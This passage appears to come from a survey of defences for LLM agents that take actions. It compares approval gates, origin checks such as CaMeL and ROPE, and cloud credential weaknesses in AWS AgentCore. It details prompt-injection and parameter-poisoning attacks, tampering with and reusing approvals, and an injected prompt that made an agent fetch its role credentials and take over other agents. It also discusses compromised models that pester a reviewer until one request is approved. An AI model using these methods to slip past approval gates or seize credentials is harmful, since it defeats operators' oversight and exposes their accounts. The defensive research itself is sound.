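The upper bound on the error rate is 26% for the 10 legitimate calls, so the result is compatible with a false-denial rate of one in five. The bound is 10% for the 29 adaptive attacks and 6% for the 48 written ones. These bounds assume that the test calls are a random sample of the calls the check will receive in use, which hand-written attacks are not. The hand-written attacks cover the mistakes their author thought of and one, involving NaN, that the author had already made.

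### The same answer for an injected and a poisoned model

Mellafe Zuvic claims that ScopeGate works equally well whether prompt injection or poisoned weights caused the harmful call. ScopeGate receives the tool's name, the values passed to it, some trusted context and the operator's policy, but no information about why the model made the call, so two identical calls get the same answer. This is valuable because nobody has a reliable way to find a hidden trigger in a model's weights, and ScopeGate's check does not require one.

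The claim depends on keeping models out of the policy. Mellafe Zuvic excludes anything derived from a model's output, even indirectly and even if the model produced it long before the agent ran. If a poisoned model helped compile the list of approved accounts, the attacker's account could already be on it. Many companies would find this condition inconvenient, since drafting rules is the sort of work they would give to a model.

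A poisoned model file can contain malicious code as well as altered weights, and that code runs when a program loads the file. Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate as part of the agent's application. If that application also loads the model, the malicious code could run alongside ScopeGate's check and might bypass it. ScopeGate can also run as a separate proxy or a central gateway, which would probably be safer against this attack, but the evaluation did not include either setup.

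No experiment involved a poisoned model either, so the claim rests on the argument. That argument concerns identical calls, but the two kinds of model may make different ones. An injected model tries what the stranger asked for, which the policy may well forbid, whereas a poisoned model that has learned the policy can pick the most harmful call that ScopeGate allows.

### Attacks written by strangers for money

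*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a later and much larger test of a similar check. APort Technologies, a company that develops authorization for agents, ran a public competition with $6,500 in prizes. Participants tried to talk a payment agent in a simulated bank into paying someone its policy did not permit. The company replayed the resulting 4,371 attacks against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without a fixed check on each payment.

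On the levels where the policy permitted some recipients and forbade others, the models alone made a forbidden payment in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check in place, they made none in 69,297 runs. In 25,370 of those runs, a payment to a permitted recipient succeeded, so the check was not blocking every payment.

The sample is effectively smaller than the number of runs, since one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 of the 790 sessions, and 67 came from a single session. Given that the observed rate was zero, Uchibeke therefore calculates the upper bound on the true rate from the number of sessions, which gives about 3 divided by 790, or 0.38%. Using the number of runs would give 0.004%.

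Most of the successful attacks used a forged record stating that the bank had already verified the recipient. This forgery worked at least once on seven of the models. It did not affect the check, because the check compared the actual recipient with the list and never read the conversation. Five of the fourteen models made no forbidden payment even without the check, so a good choice of model would have provided much of the protection needed against casual attackers.

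The experiment provides little evidence about harm that agents can do within their permissions. On one level of the experiment, the models requested a payment in 79.4% of runs, almost always to the permitted recipient. Uchibeke acknowledges not determining which of these payments had a legitimate purpose. If an attacker benefited from the company paying a permitted supplier twice, the results would not show it.

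### A system that treats the agent as its opponent

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, makes the harsher assumption that the agent, or someone who has taken control of it, is deliberately working toward a harmful goal. This opponent can write any command, alter a file after approval, and forge or reuse approvals, but it cannot change the gate, the rules or the log.

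Separation of duties is the accounting principle that no one person may both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. In Jing's version, a planner drafts an action, and a policy gate with 17 rules allows it, blocks it or sends it to a human for approval. An executor then runs what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The actions are commands and file operations on a Windows computer, so the results apply to cloud changes only by analogy.

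Jing wrote 313 test cases before evaluating any version of the system. They consist of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with an approved action or its approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. The main figures cover only the disguised actions, excluding five that could not have run on any computer.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted (of 117) | Ordinary tasks refused (of 54) |
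|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that examines the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full approval system | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Nearly a third of the attacks got past the full approval system because a command can be written in many ways, and fixed rules about text miss some of them. The sandbox, which is part of the operating system's protection, acts when a program tries to change a file, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. It stopped 27 attacks that the gate had let through.

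Something similar should hold in the cloud. A gate in front of the agent is useful, but the account's own rules take effect at the resource, where they refuse changes from any identity except the broker's. The web-service agent also has an advantage over Jing's, because its proposals have fixed fields that leave little room to disguise an attack. Jing tested a version of the gate that accepted only structured proposals, and it let through 4 of the 18 attacks that could take that form (22.2%). Because there were so few attacks, the 95% interval runs from 9% to 45%.

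The 7.7% figure requires some caution. Jing calculated it with a program that predicts what the sandbox would do, then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates are close, but none of the five attacks that the program expected to succeed was among the five that did.

Three of those five only deleted files inside the agent's workspace, and temporary files the agent made contaminated a fourth result. The fifth deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, with no warning or error. The prediction program treated any file that the sandbox protected from writing as also protected from deletion, which was not always true.

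The sandbox still made a large difference. When Jing repeated 88 of the attacks with it switched off, 45 that the sandbox had refused went through, and none that had previously gone through failed. In an early attempt at this comparison, two attacks escaped the test copy and deleted a protected file belonging to the live system. An automatic check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file.

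### Why an approval must cover the exact bytes and work only once

Jing's tests exposed four defects in the system, none of which had come up in design reviews. Two concerned approvals, and a company could easily make the same two mistakes.

In the original design, an approval referred to the description of the intended action. Suppose the web-service agent receives approval to run a script that restarts one server, then replaces the script's contents with commands that delete the server's data. The description has not changed, so the approval still appears valid. Jing actually ran seven variants of this substitution, and two of them deleted a decoy file.

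The remedy is a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact bytes of the file. The gate records the digest when it approves the script, and the gate and the executor both recalculate it before the script runs. If even one character has changed, the digest is different and the executor refuses to run the script. None of the seven variants ran after this fix. When Jing added the executor's part of the check to the full system, it blocked 28 of 31 tampering attempts, up from 19. The broker built by He and Yu does a similar check on cloud changes, comparing each request with the signed contract.

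The other defect let an agent reuse an approval. By using an approval to remove one server six times over, an agent could cut the web service from 10 servers to 4. Jing's system at first blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse approvals, but it blocked all of them after each approval was limited to one use. The executor records the use itself because, if a separate program did this and crashed, the approval would remain valid.

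*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that marking a token as used prevents only the reuse of that token. An agent that can obtain a fresh token from the same human confirmation can repeat the action. The system therefore has to count uses against the confirmed action, across all tokens issued for it.

Other agent products have had the same problems. Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories about three products in use in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. All the flaws have since been fixed. In 12 of the advisories, the product did something the approval did not cover. In the other 5, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. Such mistakes could affect many companies, because 15 of 21 production agent systems rely on some form of approval while the agent runs, according to a survey cited in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026).

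The remaining defects in Jing's system were less dramatic and perhaps harder to notice. A programming error made two kinds of proposal fail every time, and the gate treated each failure as a refusal, so the system looked stricter when part of it was broken. The audit log also lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once, 9.66% with two programs and 31.32% with eight, so an investigator could have searched it for a harmful action and found nothing. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

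### Telling the model to ask first

A much simpler alternative is to tell the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, then had each of them judge 150 of the cases five times.

| Control | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to Claude Opus 5 | 89.8% | 3.3% |
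| Instruction to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% | 0% |
| Instruction to GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 0% |
| Jing's system with the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The counting rule makes these poor results look worse than they are. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that no human is present and the agent may approve its own request. A model that followed the instruction perfectly by asking before every dangerous action would therefore have failed every time. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in 32.7% of all its decisions, including those on ordinary tasks, and allowed the action in the rest. If an attentive person had answered the requests, all three models would have permitted fewer attacks.

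The rule is reasonable for an agent that runs unattended, and Jing also applied it to the gate's own requests for approval. The models were given only a sample of the cases, so the gap between them and the full system is approximate.

The models were also inconsistent. Although Jing set them to be as repeatable as possible, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. An adversarial agent facing such a reviewer could ask again. The models cost an average of $0.22 per decision, while a fixed gate needs no model calls.

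### What each test counted as success

| Study | Source of the attacks | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kenney and colleagues | None; the researchers' own code looked for keys | Probes with the expected result |
| Mellafe Zuvic | The author, then GLM-5.2 | Unauthorized calls that the check allowed |
| Jing | The author, acting as a hostile agent | Attacks that the system permitted or referred for approval |
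| Uchibeke | Competitors, replayed through 14 models | Payments to a forbidden recipient in a simulated bank |

ScopeGate's 0% and Jing's 7.7% do not show that ScopeGate is the better system, because ScopeGate compared a few structured values with a list, while Jing's gate had to interpret free-text commands. Jing's figure also counts every attack the gate permitted, whether or not it would have done damage. The runs against the real sandbox and the decoy files show that some would have.

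Kenney and colleagues, Mellafe Zuvic and Jing all tested systems they had built, using test sets they had also written. People who design a check tend to test for the failures they designed it to prevent, so the bugs they found are more convincing than the zeros they reported. Developers also rarely want to publish defects in their own product. Uchibeke's experiment was considerably better because the attacks came from outsiders who would earn money by succeeding, but the company that makes the check still ran it.

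### How much legitimate work the checks refuse

Kenney and colleagues did not measure false denials. Uchibeke declines to estimate them because every request in the competition came from an attack. The two reported rates are ScopeGate's 0 of 10 and Jing's 11.1% (6 of 54 tasks, 95% interval 5% to 22%).

The program that predicted the sandbox's behavior initially predicted 11 refusals, or 20.4%. Jing found that it had mistaken five read-only tasks for attempts to write. The other six refusals were real and came from a mismatch in limits. The gate allowed the agent to write to its workspace and to a folder for temporary files, while the sandbox allowed writes only in a smaller area. Each limit was sensible alone, but the agent could get approval for a task that the sandbox then refused. Setting the same limits in both places would presumably remove many of these refusals without weakening security.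 For the web service, the equivalent would be a broker that approves up to 14 servers in an account limited to 12.

Other experiments suggest that false denials depend heavily on where the rules come from. They can be rare when the permitted change is known in advance. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, a fixed gate let agents based on two small models carry out all 80 pre-approved changes. It also refused none of 30 harmless tasks.

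Enforcement software blocks more legitimate work when it has to predict what a task will require. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a model read each task and planned which tools it would need, and a checker blocked calls outside the plan. This blocked 16.2% of legitimate tasks, mostly because the plan had left out a necessary tool. Also requiring the calls to follow the planned order raised the figure to 31.1%, but reduced successful attacks by only 2.2 percentage points. That second rule would seriously hamper an operations agent, since the order of a diagnosis depends on what the logs contain.

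Permissions that fit one task may not fit the next. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested Progent, a system that derives an agent's permissions from the user's request, in sessions with two tasks. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when Progent kept the permissions from the first request, and in 41 when it derived new ones for each request.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, instead used a model to translate written company policies into rules. At first, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed to authenticate anyone. Automatic checks had to repair or reject 37% of the rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. One rule from another policy passed those checks but blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in tasks that the agent had completed correctly. The researchers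 caught it by replaying recordings of the agent's earlier work. The web-service team could do the same just as easily with its past repairs.

Completion of ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8% with the finished rules and to 62.5% with Progent. The test had only 16 tasks, so the difference between the two systems could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues' gate refused every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attack runs the agent redirected the injected payment to someone the account had paid before, which the rules allowed.

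Designers also have to choose what happens when a check breaks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes fixed checks for a customer-service agent that let a call proceed if the check crashes, so that programming errors cannot cause false denials. ScopeGate refuses the call instead. Refusing is safer against an adversarial model, which could otherwise look for an input that crashes the check. But Jing's broken proposals show that refusals caused by a bug can be mistaken for strict enforcement. If the system counts its own errors separately from its refusals, engineers can find such a bug without letting unchecked calls through.

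## Experiments on attacker-chosen values in legitimate actions

ScopeGate stopped forbidden payments by comparing the recipient with a list that the operator had written in advance. Often nobody can write such a list, because the agent's job is to find the value, such as the account number on a new bill or the address of whoever asked for a report. An attacker who can supply the account number can receive the money even though the agent uses the right tool for the task the user gave it.

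### How often the attack works

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*. They built 144 test cases on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. The agent received each request twice, once with clean data and once after the attacker had changed something an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email, a review or the note on a bank transfer. The attacker could not change the request itself or protected records such as a saved payee. An attack succeeded if the attacker's value appeared in a tool call the agent executed.

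Without a defence, 134 of the 144 attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and 83 against the older GPT-4o. Defences against ordinary injection helped little. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request hidden and flags any tool call that appears both times, since something in the data must have caused it. It still let through 79.2% of the attacks on Qwen, because the user wanted the payment call and there was no extra action to flag.

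In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) found a related weakness in a defence of the same name. The defence alters an open model's internal activity while the model reads tool output, so that it is less inclined to treat that text as instructions. Russinovich searched for wordings that would defeat the defence and succeeded on 3 of 18 samples when the attacker wanted a different tool call, but on 13 of 18 when the attacker only wanted a different value.

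The model seems to choose the value late. Simple classifiers did no better than chance at predicting whether the model would adopt the value from its internal activity as it read the planted text, but they did well from its activity as it wrote the value into its call. By then the model had usually quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning, where CounterSteer makes no changes. Retraining the model worked better than CounterSteer in these tests, but Russinovich recommends adding a control that checks where each value came from.

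### Deciding which source may set a value

Wang and colleagues built such a control, AuthorityFlow. In one of their examples, a review names a location and the agent puts it into a tool call. The review supports that value, but the user never authorized reviews to set it, so AuthorityFlow blocks the call.

AuthorityFlow first divides each tool output into regions according to who could have written them. A language model then reads the user's request and decides which regions may establish which facts. AuthorityFlow freezes these decisions before it examines any proposed value, so that a persuasive value cannot change them. When the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow works back from each value to the facts behind it. A fact $f$ that rests on evidence $E$ passes only if

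$$V(f) = S(E, f) \wedge \text{Auth}(E, f)$$

Here $S$ means that the evidence supports the fact, and $\text{Auth}$ means that every region the evidence came from was allowed to establish that fact. The call goes ahead only if every fact behind every important value passes.

The table compares AuthorityFlow with two earlier systems. DRIFT predicts the course of a task from the request and has a model judge any deviation. CaMeL tracks the source of every value.

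| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3.6-27B | Clean tasks completed, Qwen3.6-27B | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Clean tasks completed, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% | 57.6% | 81.9% |
| DRIFT | 39.6% | 86.1% | 37.5% | 79.9% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% | 5.6% | 73.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.7% | 43.8% | 2.1% | 39.6% |

AuthorityFlow reduces useful work by about 8 percentage points but greatly improves security. Most of the improvement comes from the test of authority, since removing it raised the attack success rate on Qwen from 9.0% to 62.5%. But the test depends on a language model's judgement, and 24.3% of attacks succeeded when Llama-3.3-70B was the judge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge needs to become more robust.

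Blocking a bad value also doesn't give the agent the correct one. Under attack, the Qwen agent with AuthorityFlow completed 27.1% of its tasks. Adding a step that proposed a corrected value and checked it again raised this to 58.3%.

### CaMeL

The approach goes back to CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, drawing on much older research into how information flows through programs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools, and can only return a value such as an email address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

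Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The privileged model writes three steps: read the channel, extract the address, and send the message. An instruction planted in the channel cannot add a fourth step, because the privileged model never receives it, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The interpreter therefore tags every value with its sources and who may read it, and checks these tags against a policy at each tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case in a formal language. There, the injection cannot change the subject or body of the email, and a recipient taken from untrusted text keeps its untrusted label until the policy check.

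Untrusted data can still determine which part of the program runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. If the web-service agent's program added servers when the logs showed heavy load and otherwise rolled back the latest release, a stranger who could write to the logs could choose which action it took. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways to leak information past the labels, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). They do not try to stop an injection that only produces a misleading summary.

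CaMeL's effect on task completion depends heavily on how much the agent has to learn along the way. It solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, according to its developers' figures quoted in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026). On Wang's cases, it completed less than half as many clean tasks as the undefended agent. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark that forces the agent to change its plan as it goes. Diagnosing a fault is much more like AgentDyn, because each log can change what the agent should do next.

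CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring the incident team's approval before anyone isolates a machine. This would catch some harmful sequences that checks on individual requests miss, though it also rejects some safe programs.

### ROPE, step by step

Like CaMeL, ROPE takes into account where values come from, but it doesn't require a plan. The agent works freely, and ROPE checks the values only when the agent tries to change something.

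The setup, done once for each set of tools, separates tools that only read from tools that change something or send data out. It then marks the sensitive parameters of the second group, such as the recipient of a payment, and gives each one a default rule. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft the table of these classifications and rules, and reviewed it themselves.

When a task arrives, a model called the router reads the user's request and trusted facts about the account, but no tool output. It lists the sources the user named and adjusts any default rule that doesn't fit. If the user writes "pay what Alice asks for in her email", the router lists Alice's email address as a source.

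| Rule | Values it accepts | Typical parameter |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | Values in the user's request | A new password |
| SOURCED | Values in the request or in content from a source the user named | The recipient of a payment |
| RECORD | Values in the request or in the user's own protected records | A product to buy again |
| CONST, ONEOF | One value, or a short list, that the router takes from the request | The new owner of a code repository |
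| EXPLICIT | None, unless the router fixes the target that the request names | A repository to delete |
| DEST | File paths outside folders for credentials and system files | A download folder |
| FREE | Anything | The wording of an email |

As the agent works, fixed code labels each tool output by origin. It uses the platform's own information, such as an email's verified sender, and ignores what the content claims. An email signed "Alice" but sent from another address therefore doesn't count as Alice's. A web page or file without a verified author is entirely untrusted, even if the user asked the agent to read it.

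Finally, a verifier checks each sensitive value in a proposed change. For the rules based on origin (PROMPT, SOURCED and RECORD), the values that rule $m$ accepts at step $t$ are

$$\text{Adm}_t(m) = \{v : v \text{ occurs whole in some } c \in C_t(a),\ a \in A(m)\}$$

$A(m)$ contains the origins the rule accepts, and $C_t(a)$ contains the texts from origin $a$ that the agent has read so far. "Whole" means that the value must not appear as part of a longer one, so a trusted mention of notevil.com does not admit evil.com. The change goes ahead only if every sensitive value passes. This step uses no model, so rewording the planted text cannot change whether a given value passes.

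An attacker could try to make a value look trusted by getting the agent to save it in a trusted record and read it back later. ROPE prevents this if every write to such a record must pass a rule at least as strict as the rules for later uses of that record.

### What ROPE achieved and where it failed

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn with four models, none of them recent.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, ROPE | Clean tasks completed, no defence | Clean tasks completed, ROPE |
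|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% | 0.3% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 0.3% | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8% | 0.3% | 36.7% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 0.2% | 65.0% | 45.0% |

With ROPE, the agent loses between about a sixth and two fifths of its useful work. That is a large loss, but the other defences that stopped most attacks lost more. With GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT completed 18.3% of clean tasks, half as many as ROPE. An attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds raised DRIFT's attack rate on Qwen3-235B from 7.1% to 28.5% but hardly affected ROPE. Several of ROPE's developers also worked on AgentDyn and on that adaptive attacker, so a test by an unrelated group would be useful.

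Across AgentDyn and AgentDojo, 51 attacks still succeeded. In 23, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its answer, without any tool call. In 21, the agent included harmful content in the body of a permitted message, such as a phishing link sent to the colleague the user had named. In the other 7, the user had left a sensitive value to be determined entirely by text that the attacker could write.

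The same kind of delegation causes most of the false denials. Of 96 clean tasks that failed after a refusal, 83 failed because the legitimate value appeared only in untrusted text. In one, the user asked the agent to download and pay an electricity bill, and ROPE refused the payment because the account number appeared only on the bill. A forged bill would have had the same origin as the real one, so an origin check has to refuse both or accept both. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes tasks like this as the deepest open problem for such defences. The usual answer is to ask the user, but repeated requests may tire them.

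### A fully compromised model

These attacks all start with a non-adversarial model that reads planted content. Aljumaily and colleagues also included a fully adversarial model. They wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 tools, including ones that change a configuration, set a value on industrial equipment and run shell commands. The tasks and tools are all synthetic.

The compromised model is simulated by a program that always obeys the attacker and tries every variation of every attack in a library. The experiments also included two small real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same tasks. These were ordinary models that read fixed planted instructions, with 156 attack runs for each combination of model and defence.

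| Defence | Simulated compromised model | Qwen2.5-1.5B (real) | Qwen2.5-7B (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 100% | 65% | 55% |
| Marking untrusted text, plus a model that looks for injections | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 92% | 42% | 67% |
| Careful checks on values | 62% | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 23% | 1% | 8% |

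Each figure is the share of attack runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The defence in the third row stopped every attack on the 7B model but none by the compromised model. The second result is a reasonable assumption built into the simulation, not a finding.

The fixed checks worked better, especially the more careful ones. The 33 working attack variants used tricks such as adding a second recipient or disguising a file path. A naive check on values would have admitted 18 of them, a careful check 6, and the task-bound permissions 1. The task-bound permissions did not stop false or harmful content in a permitted action. All 14 successful attacks on the real models came from one task, in which the agent wrote a false report about pressure.

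Aljumaily and colleagues put the simulated model's average harm under task-bound permissions at 0.69 out of 10, with no severe actions. These results probably understate the risk. They score severity by tool, so writing a file counts as 3 whatever it contains, but a false pressure report could be far worse in a real plant. The permissions also match the list that decides whether an action counts as an attack, which makes a low rate partly inevitable, as they acknowledge. A program that works through a library may also miss the worst permitted action.

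The experiments tested human review only in simulation. Sending actions to a reviewer once the agent had read untrusted text cut the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26. Without the fixed checks, the compromised model repeated its requests until the simulated reviewer approved one, and it achieved a severe action in every run. Limiting the model to one request per run reduced the share of runs with a severe action to 17.3%.

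### The origin check on the web service

None of these studies tests cloud operations. ROPE's closest test is a GitHub suite, where the agent can add login keys and transfer repositories. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of controls for cloud engineering, but those controls cover identity, permissions and isolation, not where values come from. We can therefore only infer how well the method would protect the web-service agent.

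ROPE starts from a user's request, but the web-service agent often starts from an alert that contains no address or version, so the rules would have to rely on the company's records. The owner could require the source range in a firewall change to come from the network inventory and a software version to come from the list of approved releases.

An attacker might plant a log entry claiming that health checks from 203.0.113.0/24 are failing and that the firewall should admit this range. If the agent then proposes the change, the check blocks it because the range appears only in the log, however plausible the entry looks. A fixed list of ranges would also block the change, but somebody would have to update the list for each new office. With an origin rule, a range becomes acceptable when the network team adds it to the inventory.

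A value from a trusted source can still be unsuitable for a particular action. The inventory may well contain 0.0.0.0/0, the whole internet, because the public website is open to everyone on port 443. ROPE checks each value separately, so it would accept the same range for port 22. The owner still needs a rule about which address ranges are allowed on which ports.

The number of servers is harder to check because the agent infers it from traffic, error rates and response times, and the right answer, perhaps 13, may not appear in any trusted text. An origin rule would then reject a correct proposal, while FREE would accept any number. Matching text also works badly for small numbers, since a 4 somewhere in the inventory could let a proposal for 4 servers through. Ma and colleagues accept that ROPE can't protect numbers an agent computes.

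The company could use fixed code to calculate the number of servers from measured load, so that the model only requests an adjustment. But an outsider can influence that measurement, so the bounds of 8 to 14 servers would still be necessary.

An adversarial model faces some of the same limits as a model misled by prompt injection. ROPE's guarantee holds however the agent behaves, so an adversarial model could not open the firewall to an accomplice's address that appears in no accepted source. But it could pick the approved release with the worst security hole, or the widest address range in the inventory, and the origin check would pass either choice. Ma and colleagues note that the check does not establish whether the user intended a particular use of a value.

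Some of these designs also trust a model in a role that an adversarial model could exploit. CaMeLoT trusts any value that the privileged model writes directly into its program. This is sensible against injection, because that model never reads the stranger's text, but a poisoned privileged model could write in the attacker's address. AuthorityFlow's main tests used the same Qwen model as agent and judge, so a poisoned copy would be approving its own calls.

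ROPE's router could loosen the rules in the same way. Even routers that haven't been poisoned do this by mistake. Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67 rules over 60 tasks, and 5.8% of attacks then succeeded. Ma and colleagues tested a setting that discards every change that would make a rule looser than its default. No attack succeeded with any of the four routers, but with the three cheaper ones the agent completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of its clean tasks. With this setting, a poisoned router could only make the rules stricter, but an attacker could still use that to block an urgent repair.

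## Security tests of cloud agent platforms

An origin check can stop only the requests that pass through it. An agent that gets a working cloud credential from somewhere else can call the provider directly, and the provider will treat the request as valid. Several security teams have found such credentials on the machines that run agents in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS platform that DevOps Agent runs on.

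### How a machine gets its role's credentials

AWS gives a cloud server a role and supplies temporary credentials for that role through the metadata service, so that no permanent key has to be stored on the server. The service has a local address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Any of those programs can get the credentials, because the service has no way to identify which program the developer intended to use them.

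BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes the same arrangement in AgentCore. Each agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine that separates it from other software on the same hardware. The agent's program needs credentials to call AWS's model service, for example, but any other code that runs in the microVM can request the same credentials and get them.

An agent may be able to get credentials from its machine's metadata service even if nobody put them in its instructions or files. A tool that fetches web pages may also be able to fetch the service's local address, and the harness then adds the credentials to the model's input as it would a web page. A tool that runs code can request them just as the agent's own program does. If an outsider gets a server to make a request that the outsider could not make directly, the attack is called server-side request forgery.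 It is a confused deputy problem, because the metadata service trusts requests from the machine, including those an outsider caused.

AWS has two versions of this service. Version 1 answers a plain request, like the one that loads a web page. Version 2 requires the program to get a session token first, with a different kind of request, and to present it when asking for credentials. Most simple fetch tools cannot do this, but code running on the machine can, so version 2 protects an agent that only reads web pages much better than one that runs code. According to zabuqasem in *AWS Security Digest #256*, AgentCore's code sandbox did not require the token in early tests by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

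### A default role that covered every agent

What an attacker can do with a stolen credential depends on the role behind it. Unit 42 examined the default execution role created by AWS's starter toolkit, which sets up a new agent with very little work. The toolkit also creates the environment where the agent runs, a store for its memory, and a repository for its container image (the package that holds its code and files).

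The permissions in that role used wildcards, so they applied to every resource of a given type in the account. Any agent with the role could read or change the memory of every other agent, download any container image, run code in any code interpreter and start any other agent. Running code in an interpreter or starting another agent could also give the first agent permissions it did not have, because interpreters and other agents act under their own roles.

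The only remaining barrier to accessing another agent's memory was the memory store's unique identifier, which was hard to guess. But Unit 42 found the identifier in a file inside that agent's image, which the same role could download. A reviewer who considered each permission separately might have missed this risk by assuming that the identifier was secret and that downloading the image exposed only source code.

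Suppose the company that runs the web service also has a customer-support chatbot in the same AWS account, and both agents have the toolkit's role. An attacker who takes over the chatbot could then read the operations agent's memory, plant a false diagnosis in it, or start the operations agent with their own request. Filtering the web service's logs would not stop this attack because it doesn't use them.

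Wildcards in the role's permissions made this attack possible, and narrow permissions would have stopped it. The chatbot's role should allow access only to the chatbot's own memory and image. AWS agreed that the toolkit's roles did not follow least privilege and told Unit 42 that they "should never be used in a production system". Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes a reproduction by another security company, which put a malicious agent with the toolkit's role in the same account as a victim.

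### From one prompt to the whole account

Unit 42 started from an agent that an attacker already controlled. Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that secures AI agents, showed how an outsider could gain that control. It disclosed its findings under the name AgentCorruption on 8 October 2026 and presented them the same day at the SecTor conference in Toronto.

Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) describes how researchers attacked a public agent that had an ordinary tool for fetching web addresses. One injected prompt made the agent fetch its own role's temporary credentials. With these, the researchers could list and call the other agents, read their active sessions and download their code. They could also read keys and tokens from other agents' settings and from AWS Secrets Manager, a service for storing passwords and keys.

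Zenity summarizes the result as a takeover of all AgentCore agents "within an AWS account and region". One customer's chatbot did not give access to another customer's agents. Keeping the company's public chatbot and its operations agent in separate AWS accounts therefore seems a simple precaution, because a role that is too broad in the chatbot's account should not reach the operations agent.

The researchers also changed an agent's long-term memory so that it kept forwarding later conversations to them. This is a particular problem for designs that rely on short-lived credentials, because the planted instruction stays in memory after the stolen credential expires, until somebody finds it. After such an attack, a company has to check its agents' memory as well as replace its keys.

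AgentCorruption depended on two defaults, version 1 of the metadata service and the broad role. Version 2 would have kept the credential from an attacker who had only a simple fetch tool. A network rule or a check in the tool that refused local addresses would have done the same. With a narrow role, the attacker could have done little with the credential.

Under the strict design, the web-service agent's role can only read telemetry and submit proposals. Someone who stole that role's credential could submit harmful proposals, but the broker would check them as usual. The thief could also read the logs without going through the agent.

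### Permission to run code amounts to permission to use the role

Some attackers don't need to start with a prompt because they already have some permissions in the company's AWS account. They may be contractors, or they may have stolen an employee's key or compromised another program. They might then be able to use those permissions to gain stronger ones.

Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* examined the code interpreter, a separate environment where agents run the code they write. AWS's standard interpreter has no credentials, but a customer can create one with an execution role, for instance to let it read stored files. Anyone with permission to run code in that interpreter can then use it to do whatever its role allows. An administrator who thinks of this as permission to run calculations may therefore give someone access to the role without realizing it.

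Companies often protect sensitive resources with a resource policy, a rule attached to the resource that lists who may use it. Sonrai Security found that AgentCore did not support resource policies. A company using AgentCore instead had to review the permissions of every identity in its account or write an organization-wide deny rule, which an ordinary developer cannot do. The interpreter's sandbox mode also did not fully isolate it, since several operations on AWS's file storage still worked.

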